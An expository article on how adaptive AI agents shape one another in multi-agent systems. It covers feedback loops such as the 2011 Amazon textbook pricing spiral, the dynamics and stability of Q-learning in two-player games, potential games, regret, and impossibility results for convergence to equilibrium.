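# How AI agents that adapt to one another shape the systems they form

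## What it means for AI agents to shape one another

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same setting and affect one another's results. Programs that set prices for online shops, trade shares or bid for advertising space form such systems, and so do language models that exchange messages while they work on a task or act for different people. Many of these programs adapt by changing what they do in response to what they observe. When they adapt to one another, the group can behave in ways that no designer chose, even though each program works as its owner intended. Research on these systems draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward.

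### Agents, rewards and games

An agent is a system that observes, acts and has some measure of success that its behaviour tends to increase. A chess program is an agent, and so is a bot that changes a shop's prices every hour to raise the shop's profit. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A policy can be one line of arithmetic ("charge 2% less than the cheapest rival") or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The reward is a number that the agent receives after an action and that measures its success. Most agents aim for a high total reward over time, and designers often make later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

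Reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely because reward followed it. A simple learner keeps a running estimate of the reward each action tends to bring. It raises the estimate when the reward is better than expected, lowers it when the reward is worse, and favours the actions with high estimates. It also has to try actions it does not currently rate best, to find out whether one of them is better. Its exploration rate is how often it does this. Many learning methods control this rate through a number called the temperature, written T. At a high T the learner picks almost at random, and at a T near zero it nearly always takes the action it rates best.

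A signal is anything that one agent produces and another observes and uses to decide what to do, such as a rival's price, a message, a rating or a ranking. A weather forecast that a pricing bot uses is data but not a signal.

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's reward depends on the others' actions as well as its own. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the row player's points first and the column player's second.

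| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here defection is the best response to both cooperation (5 against 3) and defection (1 against 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and a game can have more than one. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equally good equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds.

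These definitions describe agents whose strategies are fixed. Learning is harder because other learners make an agent's environment non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation stops bringing the same reward. Suppose agent A plays the prisoner's dilemma many times against agent B, which cooperates with probability q. A earns an average of 3q points per round by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, by defecting. While B cooperates nine times in ten, defecting earns A an average of 4.6 points. Once B has learned to defect nine times in ten, defecting earns A only 1.4. A's estimate from the early rounds is now too high by more than three points, even though the rules and A's action have not changed.

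In the prisoner's dilemma, a change in the other agent's behavior does little harm to A's choice, since defection remains the best response. On the narrow road, the best response switches to keeping right once the other driver keeps right more than half the time. A naive learner, which treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment, keeps adjusting to behavior that has since changed. Guarantees from the single-agent case can also disappear. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, provably reaches the best policy for a lone agent under modest conditions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the same method can cycle instead when several agents have partly conflicting interests.

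### Coupled agents and their look-alikes

Agents are coupled when their rewards or observations depend on one another's behaviour, so that when one adapts, it changes what the others adapt to. The influence must run both ways, whether directly, through other agents or through something they share, such as a market. Each agent must also change its behaviour in response. This can mean learning, which changes the agent's policy, or simply reacting, where a fixed policy gives a different output because its input has changed.

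A diagram makes the test easier to apply. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents as a set of points with arrows between them. An arrow from one agent to another means that the second receives the first one's output, normally one step later. An agent's input at any step consists of the outputs it receives plus feedback from outside, such as human instructions or sensor readings. Coupling requires a closed path in this diagram, so that an agent's output can come back to it. The formalism counts everything from the physical environment as outside feedback, so the arrows leave out any loop that runs through the environment, and an analyst has to add it by hand. For example, agent A floods a market, the price falls, agent B reacts, and A sees the new price.

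Many systems with several agents fail the test because their agents share an environment, and may even get in one another's way, without reacting to one another. Hammond and colleagues further trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One learned American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In simulated encounters, the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The pair failed to coordinate because training had already given the two models conflicting rules. Neither model revised its rule in response to the other's, so one would expect another forty runs to go about as badly.

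A team under one controller is effectively a single agent. If one program sees the position of every robot in a warehouse and chooses every move, there is one policy and one reward, and no robot has to predict another. Hammond and colleagues discuss a different case, in which one owner sends out several separate agents with the same goal, each acting only on what it can see. Those agents can well be coupled, and they can run into problems even though they share a goal. They may choose incompatible ways of reaching it, and when the reward arrives it can be unclear whose action earned it.

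In a pipeline, influence runs in one direction. Tian and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system in which one agent turns the traveller's request into a structured query, another finds flights, another takes the payment, and a promotion agent may add an advertisement at the end. A mistake at the start can spoil everything after it, but nothing the payment agent does changes what the first agent receives. One backward link is enough to change this. In their warehouse example, goods pass from a scanning robot to a picker, a quality checker and a dispatcher. Once the checker can send defective items back for re-picking, the picker's output returns to it as input, and the two form a loop. If the picker then changes how it picks, they are coupled.

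A pipeline can also become a loop over time. If the developer of the flight-booking system retrains the agent that reads requests on last year's completed payments, the end of the pipeline affects its beginning a year later. So whether agents are coupled depends partly on the time scale considered, and AI agents adapt on several time scales.

### Three speeds of adaptation

The fastest way for AI agents to adapt to one another is in-context learning, in which a model's behaviour changes within one interaction because of what it has read, while its weights stay the same. A negotiating agent that has read two refusals may make a lower demand in its next message. What a model picks up from its context window, the text it can take into account at once, is lost when the interaction ends unless software saves notes and gives them to the model later.

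Weight updates are slower but last longer, carrying over into every later interaction. A training algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, changes the network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces error or raises reward.

Replacement and copying act on whole agents. Developers release a new version, users switch from one assistant to another, a firm copies the settings of its most profitable bot, or a regulator bans a product. The population can change in these ways even if no individual agent does, which biologists call selection. Hammond and colleagues compare gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive. They add that AI agents are not bound by the limits on the speed of biological change, since software can be rewritten and recombined almost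 at will.

Today's language-model agents generally adapt within their context windows, but their weights stay fixed while they are deployed, and developers replace them from time to time. Hammond and colleagues assume this arrangement when they discuss model cards, the standard documents that record how a model was developed and what it is for. They point out that model cards apply to single systems that are frozen before deployment, and that auditors would need something else for systems that learn in use. Deployed language models still get weight updates, but in batches. A developer trains the next version, perhaps partly on text that other models wrote, and then releases it, so from outside the learning looks like a replacement. A small pricing or bidding program, by contrast, can revise its estimates after every sale.

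Language-model agents can therefore be coupled even when their weights are frozen. In a long exchange between two of them, each reply is added to what the other agent reads before it writes the next one, so every pair of messages completes one feedback loop.

### Feedback, and the price of a book about flies

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. Positive feedback amplifies the first change and negative feedback reduces it, regardless of whether the result is good or bad.

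Suppose two shops use pricing bots that each charge $20 plus half of the rival's price. If both prices are $40, neither bot changes its price, because 20 plus half of 40 is 40. This is a fixed point, a state that the process leaves unchanged. If an employee then mistakenly enters $48 for one shop, the rival's bot raises its price to $44, the first bot drops to $42, the rival drops to $41, and the first drops to $40.50. Each full round reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size. The fixed point is stable because small disturbances like this one die out.

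In the spring of 2011, two sellers on Amazon drove up each other's prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook by Peter Lawrence. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the prices of two new copies after a member of his laboratory had tried to buy one. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) quotes his finding that once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

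One full round multiplies the price by the product of the two numbers:

1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.2684

The price thus grew by about 27% a round and doubled in just under three rounds. Growing ten-thousandfold, from $100 to $1 million, takes ln(10,000) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 38.7 rounds, so the price passes $1 million in the thirty-ninth round. At one round a day, that takes less than six weeks.

The two rules fit Eisen's records almost to the dollar. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, which reprints much of his account, gives the cheaper new copy's price on the first day as $1,730,045.91. Two full rounds of repricing and one more mark-up raise that to about $3,536,674. Eisen later saw the more expensive copy listed at $3,536,675.57, and rounding in the multipliers can account for the difference.

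The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed, dropping to $134.97, or 1.27059 times profnath's. Prices then began to climb again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price at $237.19 on 23 April, roughly where three or four more rounds would have put it.

Each rule looks sensible on its own. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent secures the lowest offer while giving up little revenue. According to Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly*, Eisen guessed that bordeebook marked up its price because it had no copy of the book, relied on its better feedback record to attract a buyer, and would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill the order. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, either rule would set its price once, at $99.83 or $127.06, and stop. Prices spiraled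 because the two rules responded to each other and the product of their multipliers exceeded 1, and any such pair will do the same.

Neither bot learned anything. The mark-up was the same after the crash as before it, and by Eisen's account the undercutting rule held throughout the week he watched it. A runaway loop requires agents that react to each other, but they don't have to learn. It also requires that nothing outside the loop limit it. Used copies of the same book started at $35.54 on the same page, and a rule that took those prices into account, or a simple price ceiling, would have stopped the rise early. Hammond and colleagues mention the case in a footnote as amusing and harmless, and describe the bots as repeatedly lowering and raising their prices. Under the rules Eisen described, however, neither price fell until the reset, because profnath raised its price each day to slightly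 below bordeebook's current price.

It is hard to tell how common such loops are. Eisen thought it impossible that he had stumbled on the only one. Fortune (2020) listed runaway algorithms among four likely reasons for absurd prices in online shops, but its example was this same textbook, nine years later.

### Equilibria and trajectories

Game theorists usually judge a system by asking which sets of policies could persist, called equilibria, and whether they are good. Hammond and colleagues argue that this static view misses much of what can go wrong among agents that adapt, and that one should treat the group as a dynamical system, a set of quantities with equations for how each changes over time. If the agents' policies are fixed, only their actions and the state of the environment change. The Amazon bots had fixed policies, so only the prices changed. If the agents learn, their policies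 change too, and the learning algorithm and its settings, such as the size of each learning step, determine how.

The case of the two textbook sellers shows how little the static view can reveal. The only pair of prices that satisfies both sellers' rules at once is zero and zero, and any positive prices move away from it. Someone who looked only for the system's resting points would have learned nothing about how a book came to be priced at $23.7 million. It would have been more useful to ask how fast the price was growing and who was watching. Even when the equilibrium is known, the path to it can matter a great deal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one pair of learners might fall into mutual defection within ten rounds, while another pair cooperates for a thousand rounds first. Both pairs end in the same place, but each member of the slower pair collects 3,000 points on the way.

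Auctions are a more practical example. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding what the item is truly worth to it, whatever the others do. Hammond and colleagues cite 2024 work by Paes Leme and colleagues on bidding programs that adapt in such auctions. These programs' bids can be unstable and fail to converge to the true values, as the auction's design intended. Other systems may cycle, behave chaotically or change abruptly after a small disturbance. Speed matters as well, and Hammond and colleagues single it out in the 2010 flash crash in American share prices, though the two booksellers' owners failed to keep up with only one round of changes a day.

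The case for watching trajectories rests more on theory than on evidence about advanced AI. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most work so far concerns small, abstract games with simple learners, and in February 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems at the time. Equilibria are still useful because systems that settle often settle at one. But an equilibrium can be found from the payoffs alone, while a trajectory also depends on the rule by which each agent changes and where the agents start.

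## Learning as a dynamical system

Calculating a trajectory requires an equation for how each agent's policy changes. Researchers have derived such equations for Q-learning from its learning rule. With two agents and two actions, there are only two equations, which a reader can solve by hand near an equilibrium.

### From estimates to equations

Take an agent that plays the same game over and over and remembers nothing of earlier rounds except its estimates. For each action i it stores a number Qᵢ, called a Q-value. After trying the action and receiving a reward r, it makes this update:

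new Qᵢ = old Qᵢ + α (r − old Qᵢ)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. If the estimate is 2, the reward is 5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.3. Each update gives the old estimate a weight of 1 − α, so the influence of old rewards fades.

The agent then has to turn its Q-values into a policy. The softmax rule, also called Boltzmann exploration, gives action i the probability

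xᵢ = e^(Qᵢ/T) / (the sum of e^(Qₖ/T) over all actions k)

The agent's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values, and a lower T makes those differences matter more. If two actions have Q-values of 2.3 and 2.0, the agent picks the better one 57% of the time at T = 1 and 95% of the time at T = 0.1.

These rules work in jumps, which are awkward to analyse. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, smooth them out. They replace each single reward with rᵢ, the average reward that action i earns against the other agent's current policy. This is reasonable if the agents play many rounds between changes of policy, an assumption that Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, state outright: learning is very slow compared with interaction. Kianercy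 and Galstyan then let the updates become small and frequent, so that each Q-value moves smoothly at the rate

Qᵢ′ = α (rᵢ − Qᵢ)

where the prime marks a rate of change over time.

The next step is to get from Q-values to probabilities. According to the softmax rule, ln xᵢ equals Qᵢ/T minus a term that is the same for every action. An action's probability therefore grows when its Q-value rises faster than the average Q-value does:

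xᵢ′/xᵢ = (1/T) (Qᵢ′ − average of Qₖ′)

The average here weights each action by its current probability. Putting in the rate for Q gives

xᵢ′/xᵢ = (α/T) [(rᵢ − R) − (Qᵢ − average of Qₖ)]

where R is the average reward that the agent currently earns. The remaining Q-values drop out because, under softmax, Qᵢ − Qₖ is the same as T ln(xᵢ/xₖ). If one unit of time stands for T/α updates, the result is

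xᵢ′/xᵢ = (rᵢ − R) − T (ln xᵢ − L)

where L is the average of ln xₖ, weighted in the same way. This is the result that Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts published in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (2003). Sato and Crutchfield had reached an equation of the same form from agents whose memories of past rewards decay.

### What the two terms do

Without the second term, this is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of different types in a population change. A type whose fitness is above the population's average grows, and one below it shrinks. Here the probability of an action takes the place of a type's share, and reward takes the place of fitness. If an action earns one point more than the agent's average, its probability grows at 100% per unit of time. Growth is proportional to the action's current probability, so an action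 with probability zero would stay at zero however high its reward.

The second term prevents that by raising the probability of rarer actions, for which ln xᵢ is below the average L, and lowering the probability of more common ones. The upward push grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, so the agent never gives up any action completely. The temperature T sets the strength of this pull towards randomness. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) likens the two terms to selection and mutation in biology, or exploitation and exploration in machine learning.

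The exploration term can also be read as part of the reward. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) describes the same dynamics as a plain replicator equation in an altered game, where each agent's usual payoff is increased by T times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is. The fixed points of learning are the Nash equilibria of the altered game, known as quantal response equilibria. They approach Nash equilibria of the original game as T goes to zero.

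If an agent learns alone in an unchanging environment, the rewards rᵢ are constants, and the agent settles at the softmax policy for those rewards. A second learner makes each agent's rewards depend on the other's probabilities, so the two sets of equations have to be solved together. For an agent with two actions, write x for the probability of the first action and d for the first action's current advantage in reward over the second. The equation then shrinks to

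x′ = x(1 − x) [d − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

### Matching pennies near the equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, because any predictable player loses.

Let x be the matcher's probability of heads and y the mismatcher's. Heads earns the matcher an average of 2y − 1 and tails earns it 1 − 2y, so its advantage from heads is 4y − 2. For the mismatcher the advantage is 2 − 4x. Write a and b for the distances of x and y from one half. Close to the equilibrium, x(1 − x) is about 1/4 and ln(x/(1 − x)) is about 4a, and the same holds for y and b. The equations become

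a′ = b − Ta

b′ = −a − Tb

Suppose T is zero, the matcher plays heads 50% of the time, and the mismatcher has drifted to 55%. The matcher now does better with heads and moves that way. As soon as it passes 50%, tails becomes the better choice for the mismatcher, which moves down through 50%. That makes tails better for the matcher, which starts moving back, and the cycle repeats, with each player's adjustment lagging behind the other's.

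Whether such a chase dies out depends on the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each rate of change responds to each variable. Here its rows are (−T, 1) and (−1, −T). The eigenvalues of the Jacobian summarise what happens to a small disturbance. Their real part is the rate at which it grows or, if negative, shrinks, and their imaginary part is the speed at which it rotates. For this table they solve (T + λ)² + 1 = 0, so

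λ = −T ± i

The distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(−Tt), and the players complete one lap every 2π, or about 6.3, units of time. If T = 0, the distance stays constant and the players circle forever, but with any positive T they spiral inwards. At T = 0.1, each lap ends at 53% of its starting distance.

The linear equations hold only near the equilibrium, but in this game the conclusion extends to every starting point at which both players use both actions. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is largest, at 1/16, when both players are at 50%. At T = 0, the matcher's movement changes the product's logarithm at a rate of −8ab and the mismatcher's changes it at +8ab, so the product stays constant and every path is a closed loop. Exploration adds 2Ta ln(x/(1 − x)) to this rate for the matcher and the corresponding expression for the mismatcher. Neither term can be negative, and both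 are zero only at the equilibrium, so with any positive T the product rises toward 1/16 and both players approach 50%.

At T = 0, a disturbance moves the pair to a different loop, where it stays. The loops are therefore not limit cycles, which are closed paths that nearby paths approach. Kianercy and Galstyan showed that softmax exploration rules out limit cycles in every game with two players and two actions because, when the probabilities are written as log-odds, it makes the area covered by any patch of starting points shrink over time. This argument fails with three actions. Sato and Crutchfield found both limit cycles and chaos in variants of rock-paper-scissors, even though their agents' memories decayed.

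A slow spiral is easy to mistake for a permanent cycle. At T = 0.01, the distance from equilibrium takes 69 units of time, or eleven laps, to halve. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that Tuyls and two co-authors made this mistake in 2006, when they reported cycles in learners with positive exploration. Conversely, averages can hide a permanent cycle. At T = 0, each player shows heads exactly half the time over a whole loop, so an observer who recorded only overall frequencies would wrongly conclude that the pair was playing the Nash equilibrium.

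### Learning in steps

Real learners change their policies in jumps, and the size of the jumps matters. Let each player apply the linear equations for a short time h before it looks again at what the other is doing:

new a = a + h(b − Ta)

new b = b + h(−a − Tb)

Squaring and adding the two lines gives the new squared distance from equilibrium. The cross terms cancel, which leaves the old squared distance multiplied by (1 − hT)² + h². Each step therefore multiplies the distance itself by

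√((1 − hT)² + h²)

The pair is stable if this factor is below 1, which works out as

h < 2T/(1 + T²)

The jumps do harm because a player on a circle that moves in a straight line along its current direction ends up slightly outside the circle. This overshoot adds h² to the factor under the root, while exploration pulls the player inwards and subtracts about 2hT. When T is small, the pull is stronger than the overshoot only if h is less than about 2T.

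| Temperature T | Factor per step at h = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps (start = 1) | Largest stable h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 | 1.64 | none |
| 0.01 | 1.004 | 1.49 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.198 |

In continuous time, the pair with T = 0.01 always spirals inwards. At h = 0.1, the same pair spirals outwards in the same game. Slowing learning to h = 0.01 makes the pair stable again, but its distance from equilibrium is then multiplied by 0.99995 at each step, so it takes about 13,900 steps to halve. With T = 0.1 and h = 0.1, the distance halves in 139 steps. Fast learning with little exploration therefore destabilises a pair that would be stable if it learned slowly.

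The step h has a direct meaning for Q-learning. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) contains the exact rule for one round of learning with average rewards. Applied to a Q-learner with two actions, it says that the new log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), are 1 − α times the old ones plus α/T times the current advantage d. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies this is the same as the step above, with h equal to α/T. The stability condition for the learning rate is therefore

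α < 2T²/(1 + T²)

So lowering the temperature to get sharper play also makes learning more abrupt, because the same change in Q-values shifts the probabilities further. At T = 0.1 the pair is stable only if α is below about 0.02, and at T = 0.01 only if α is below 0.0002. Learners with α = 0.1 need a temperature above 0.23 to be stable. The row with T = 0 has no Q-learning counterpart, since α/T is undefined there. It describes agents that add up all past rewards without forgetting any, which Sato and Crutchfield call perfect memory.

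When h passes 2T/(1 + T²), the 50/50 point stops attracting the pair and begins to repel it. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's fixed points as a setting varies. With a positive temperature, the outward spiral can't continue forever, because payoffs between −1 and 1 keep the Q-values in that range, which keeps every probability away from 0 and 1. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) studied a broader family of learning rules that are also updated in discrete steps. In games like matching pennies, where the best responses run in a circle, fast learners commonly ended in limit cycles, and sometimes in chaos. They attribute this failure to settle at a fixed point to players adapting too quickly to the opponent's moves.

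### The same equations in other games

The prisoner's dilemma behaves quite differently. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperation's advantage against an opponent that cooperates with probability y is −(1 + y), which is negative whatever the opponent does. At T = 0 the equation for the first player is

x′ = −x(1 − x)(1 + y)

and the equation for the second has the same form. Both probabilities of cooperation fall from any starting point. If both agents begin by cooperating 90% of the time, they reach 10% after about three units of time, or some thirty steps of size 0.1.

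Exploration weakens the result but does not reverse it. Two agents with the same positive temperature have a single fixed point, and Kianercy and Galstyan show that all paths lead to it. At this point, the agents cooperate about once in 20,000 rounds at T = 0.1, in 10% of rounds at T = 0.5 and in 23% at T = 1. They cooperate more at higher temperatures only because they choose more randomly.

At T = 0.5, the eigenvalues in this game are about −0.41 and −0.59, with no imaginary part, so the agents approach the fixed point without circling it. The fixed point is stable for any step size h below about 3.4, which is above the largest step a Q-learner can take at this temperature (h = 2, with α = 1). In matching pennies at the same temperature, the fixed point is stable only for h below 0.8. Pangallo and colleagues found the same contrast across two-action games, with fast learners converging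 close to the equilibrium wherever repeatedly discarding inferior actions leaves only one outcome.

Independent learners end up defecting because each agent's growth rate in the equation depends only on what its actions earn against the other's present policy. The equation describes naive learners exactly, with no term for how defecting now affects what the other agent learns and, through that, the first agent's own later reward. At every moment, each agent changes its policy to earn more against the other's current policy, but as both change, their payoffs fall from nearly 3 points each towards 1.

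How agents explore can change even this result. Many Q-learners use ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent plays its top-rated action except in a small, fixed share of trials, when it picks at random. Kianercy and Galstyan cite a 2010 finding by Wunder, Littman and Babes that such learners may never settle in the prisoner's dilemma and may keep alternating between patterns of play. A small change in Q-values shifts a softmax policy slightly, but it affects an ε-greedy policy only if it changes which action is rated highest, in which case the agent switches most of its play to the new action.

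In games with several equilibria, exploration can also determine which one the agents reach. Kianercy and Galstyan work through a stag hunt, in which two hunters get 6 points each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both go for hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. At low temperatures there are two stable fixed points, one mostly stag and one mostly hare, and the starting point determines which one the hunters reach. An unstable fixed point lies between them. As the temperature rises, the unstable point and the mostly-hare point move towards each other. Solving the equations for these payoffs shows that they meet and vanish at a temperature of about 0.73. A tiny rise past that temperature moves a pair that was hunting stags only 18% of the time to about 98%, and the pair keeps hunting stags if the temperature falls again.

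### What the equations leave out

The equations describe average rewards, but agents learn from samples. In matching pennies near the equilibrium, a single round pays +1 or −1 with almost equal odds. If the opponent shows heads 55% of the time, heads is worth 0.1 per round to the matcher on average, but the average of five rounds has a standard error of about 0.45. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) compares the smooth flow with one simulated run in which agents updated after every five rounds of the hawk-dove game. The run was noisy even though each update was small. When the equations predict that a pair of agents is stable, this noise keeps pushing the agents away from the fixed point, so they hover around it. At T = 0 nothing pulls them back, so the deviations accumulate.

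The derivation also assumes that all Q-values stay current with the rewards. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the Q-value of the action it just played, so its estimates for rare actions become outdated. Kianercy and Galstyan mention a remedy in which each update is divided by the action's probability, so that rare actions get larger corrections. Without this remedy, the equation for a Q-learner contains an extra factor, and the trajectory changes.

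A bigger omission is that the agents above have no memory of the last round, so they cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a learning method related to Q-learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with states, which let agents respond to past play. For some payoffs and discount factors, there are two equilibria, one in which both agents always defect and one in which both play grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on. The learning rate does not change which equilibria exist, but it changes their basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which learning reaches each one. Depending on the Q-values, slower learning can make either grim trigger or permanent defection more likely. The finding that learners without memory end in mutual defection therefore does not automatically carry over to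 agents that remember.

Adding states also increases the number of equations. Two players with two actions and no memory need one equation each. If both remember the last round, each faces four possible situations with two Q-values for each, which makes sixteen Q-values across both players. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives equations for systems with states, where learners make different observations and update from batches of experience. The derivation also assumes that the environment settles into its long-run pattern much faster than the agents learn. An agent that receives text or images may never meet the same situation twice, so it is impossible to write one equation per situation for it.

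Neural networks also break the assumption that each estimate changes independently. A reward for action 1 in one situation changes a single number in a table of Q-values, but in a network it changes weights that many situations share, so estimates for situations the agent has not visited change too. The Jacobian still exists in principle, but it has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers mostly study these learners by simulation. Language-model agents that adapt only through their context windows fit this analysis even less well, because they apply no Q-value update during an interaction and there is no known α or T to put into the stability condition.

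## When joint learning settles, cycles or becomes chaotic

When two agents with two actions each learn without memory, they usually settle at a fixed point or circle one, and a reader can work out which by hand. With more agents or more actions, learning can behave in much more complex ways, including chaos. Mathematicians have proved that learning settles in some classes of games, and that no learning rule from a very broad class reaches equilibrium in every game.

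### Games with a shared potential

Suppose two delivery firms each use a program that picks a route into town every morning. The bridge takes 10 minutes if one firm uses it and 20 if both do, while the tunnel takes 15 minutes for one firm and 25 for both. If both firms use the tunnel, one can save 15 minutes by switching to the bridge. If both use the bridge, one can save 5 minutes by switching to the tunnel. Once they use different routes, neither gains by switching.

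Each outcome can be given a number, which is 40 if both firms use the tunnel, 30 if both use the bridge and 25 if they split up. Whenever one firm changes its route, this number changes by exactly as much as that firm's travel time. A game whose outcomes can be numbered this way is a potential game, and the number is its potential. If the firms switch one at a time, and only to save time, the potential falls at every switch. There are only a few outcomes, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

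A similar argument covers agents that change their probabilities gradually. Count the potential so that higher is better. Under the replicator equation, the probability of action i changes at the rate xᵢ(rᵢ − R), and each unit of extra probability raises the potential by rᵢ. One agent's learning therefore raises the potential at the rate

the sum of xᵢ rᵢ (rᵢ − R) over all its actions

which is the variance of its rewards across its own actions. A variance cannot be negative, so the potential rises until all the actions that an agent still uses earn the same. Gradient ascent, which moves the probabilities in the direction that raises the agent's own reward fastest, climbs the same potential.

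The argument holds only if the programs adjust in small steps or move one at a time. If both start on the bridge and respond each night to that day's traffic, both will switch to the tunnel, then both will switch back, and so on forever.

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, smooths out such reactions. Each agent assumes that the other will keep choosing actions with the frequencies seen so far, and plays its best response. In potential games and in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these beliefs converge to equilibrium. In the delivery game, the bridge is quicker as long as the other firm has used it on fewer than 75% of mornings. Two identical programs that start with the same belief will both take the bridge when the figure is below 75% and both take the tunnel when it is above. Their beliefs converge to 75%, which matches an equilibrium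 in which each firm picks its route at random. But the firms take the same road every morning, so their trips average 21.25 minutes, against the 17.5 they would average if they chose at random independently.

### Regret, and what an average can hide

An agent's regret is the extra reward per round it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the others' play unchanged. Either delivery program would have averaged 17.5 minutes by taking the bridge every morning, so its regret is 3.75 minutes per trip, which does not shrink over time.

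A no-regret learner's regret falls to zero or below whatever the other agents do. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of such methods called "follow the regularized leader". The learner adds up what each action would have earned so far and plays the mix that maximises this total minus a penalty on lopsided mixes. With an entropy penalty and continuous time, this is the replicator equation at T = 0. The paper shows that in continuous time, regret after time t is at most Ω/t, where Ω is the gap between the largest and smallest possible penalty. With n actions and an entropy penalty, Ω is ln n, so an agent that starts with two equally likely actions has a regret of at most 0.007 after 100 units of time. With discrete steps, the worst-case bound falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t.

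If every agent's regret vanishes, the frequencies of their combinations of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a common source draws a combination of actions, and no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, since no agent can gain by switching actions even after learning which one the source drew for it. Drivers at a traffic light are in a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who sees red does best to stop as long as the others obey their signals.

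A coarse correlated equilibrium guarantees more in some games than in others. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' overall action frequencies in such an equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which agents play only strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

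Even in zero-sum games, the reassuring results apply only to averages. In matching pennies without exploration, the players' loops don't show up in either overall frequencies or regret. If both players swing between showing heads 10% and 90% of the time, each player's regret over a full lap is exactly zero. But when the mismatcher is showing heads 90% of the time, the matcher could earn 0.8 points a round by switching to heads, whereas at a Nash equilibrium it could gain nothing by switching.

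### What no learning rule can guarantee

Such loops are common in zero-sum games. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof describes each player by the differences between its actions' accumulated payoffs. These payoffs depend on the opponent's mix of actions but not on the player's own, so the motion preserves volume, and a set of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink onto an equilibrium. A measure of distance from equilibrium also stays constant along each path, which keeps the path bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890 that in systems with both properties, almost every path keeps returning close to its start.

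The theorem holds for any penalty in the family, even if the players use different ones, and for networks of agents that play zero-sum games in pairs. If the equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the learners drop those actions and circle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The theorem assumes continuous time and learners that never forget a payoff. Q-learners forget payoffs, and in these same games they converge at any positive exploration rate.

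*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustment does not depend on the other agents' payoffs, though it may depend on the agent's own payoffs and on everyone's current behaviour. Agents that follow uncoupled rules are still coupled in the sense that their behaviour affects one another, but they do not know one another's goals. Programs that belong to competing firms will normally be in this position.

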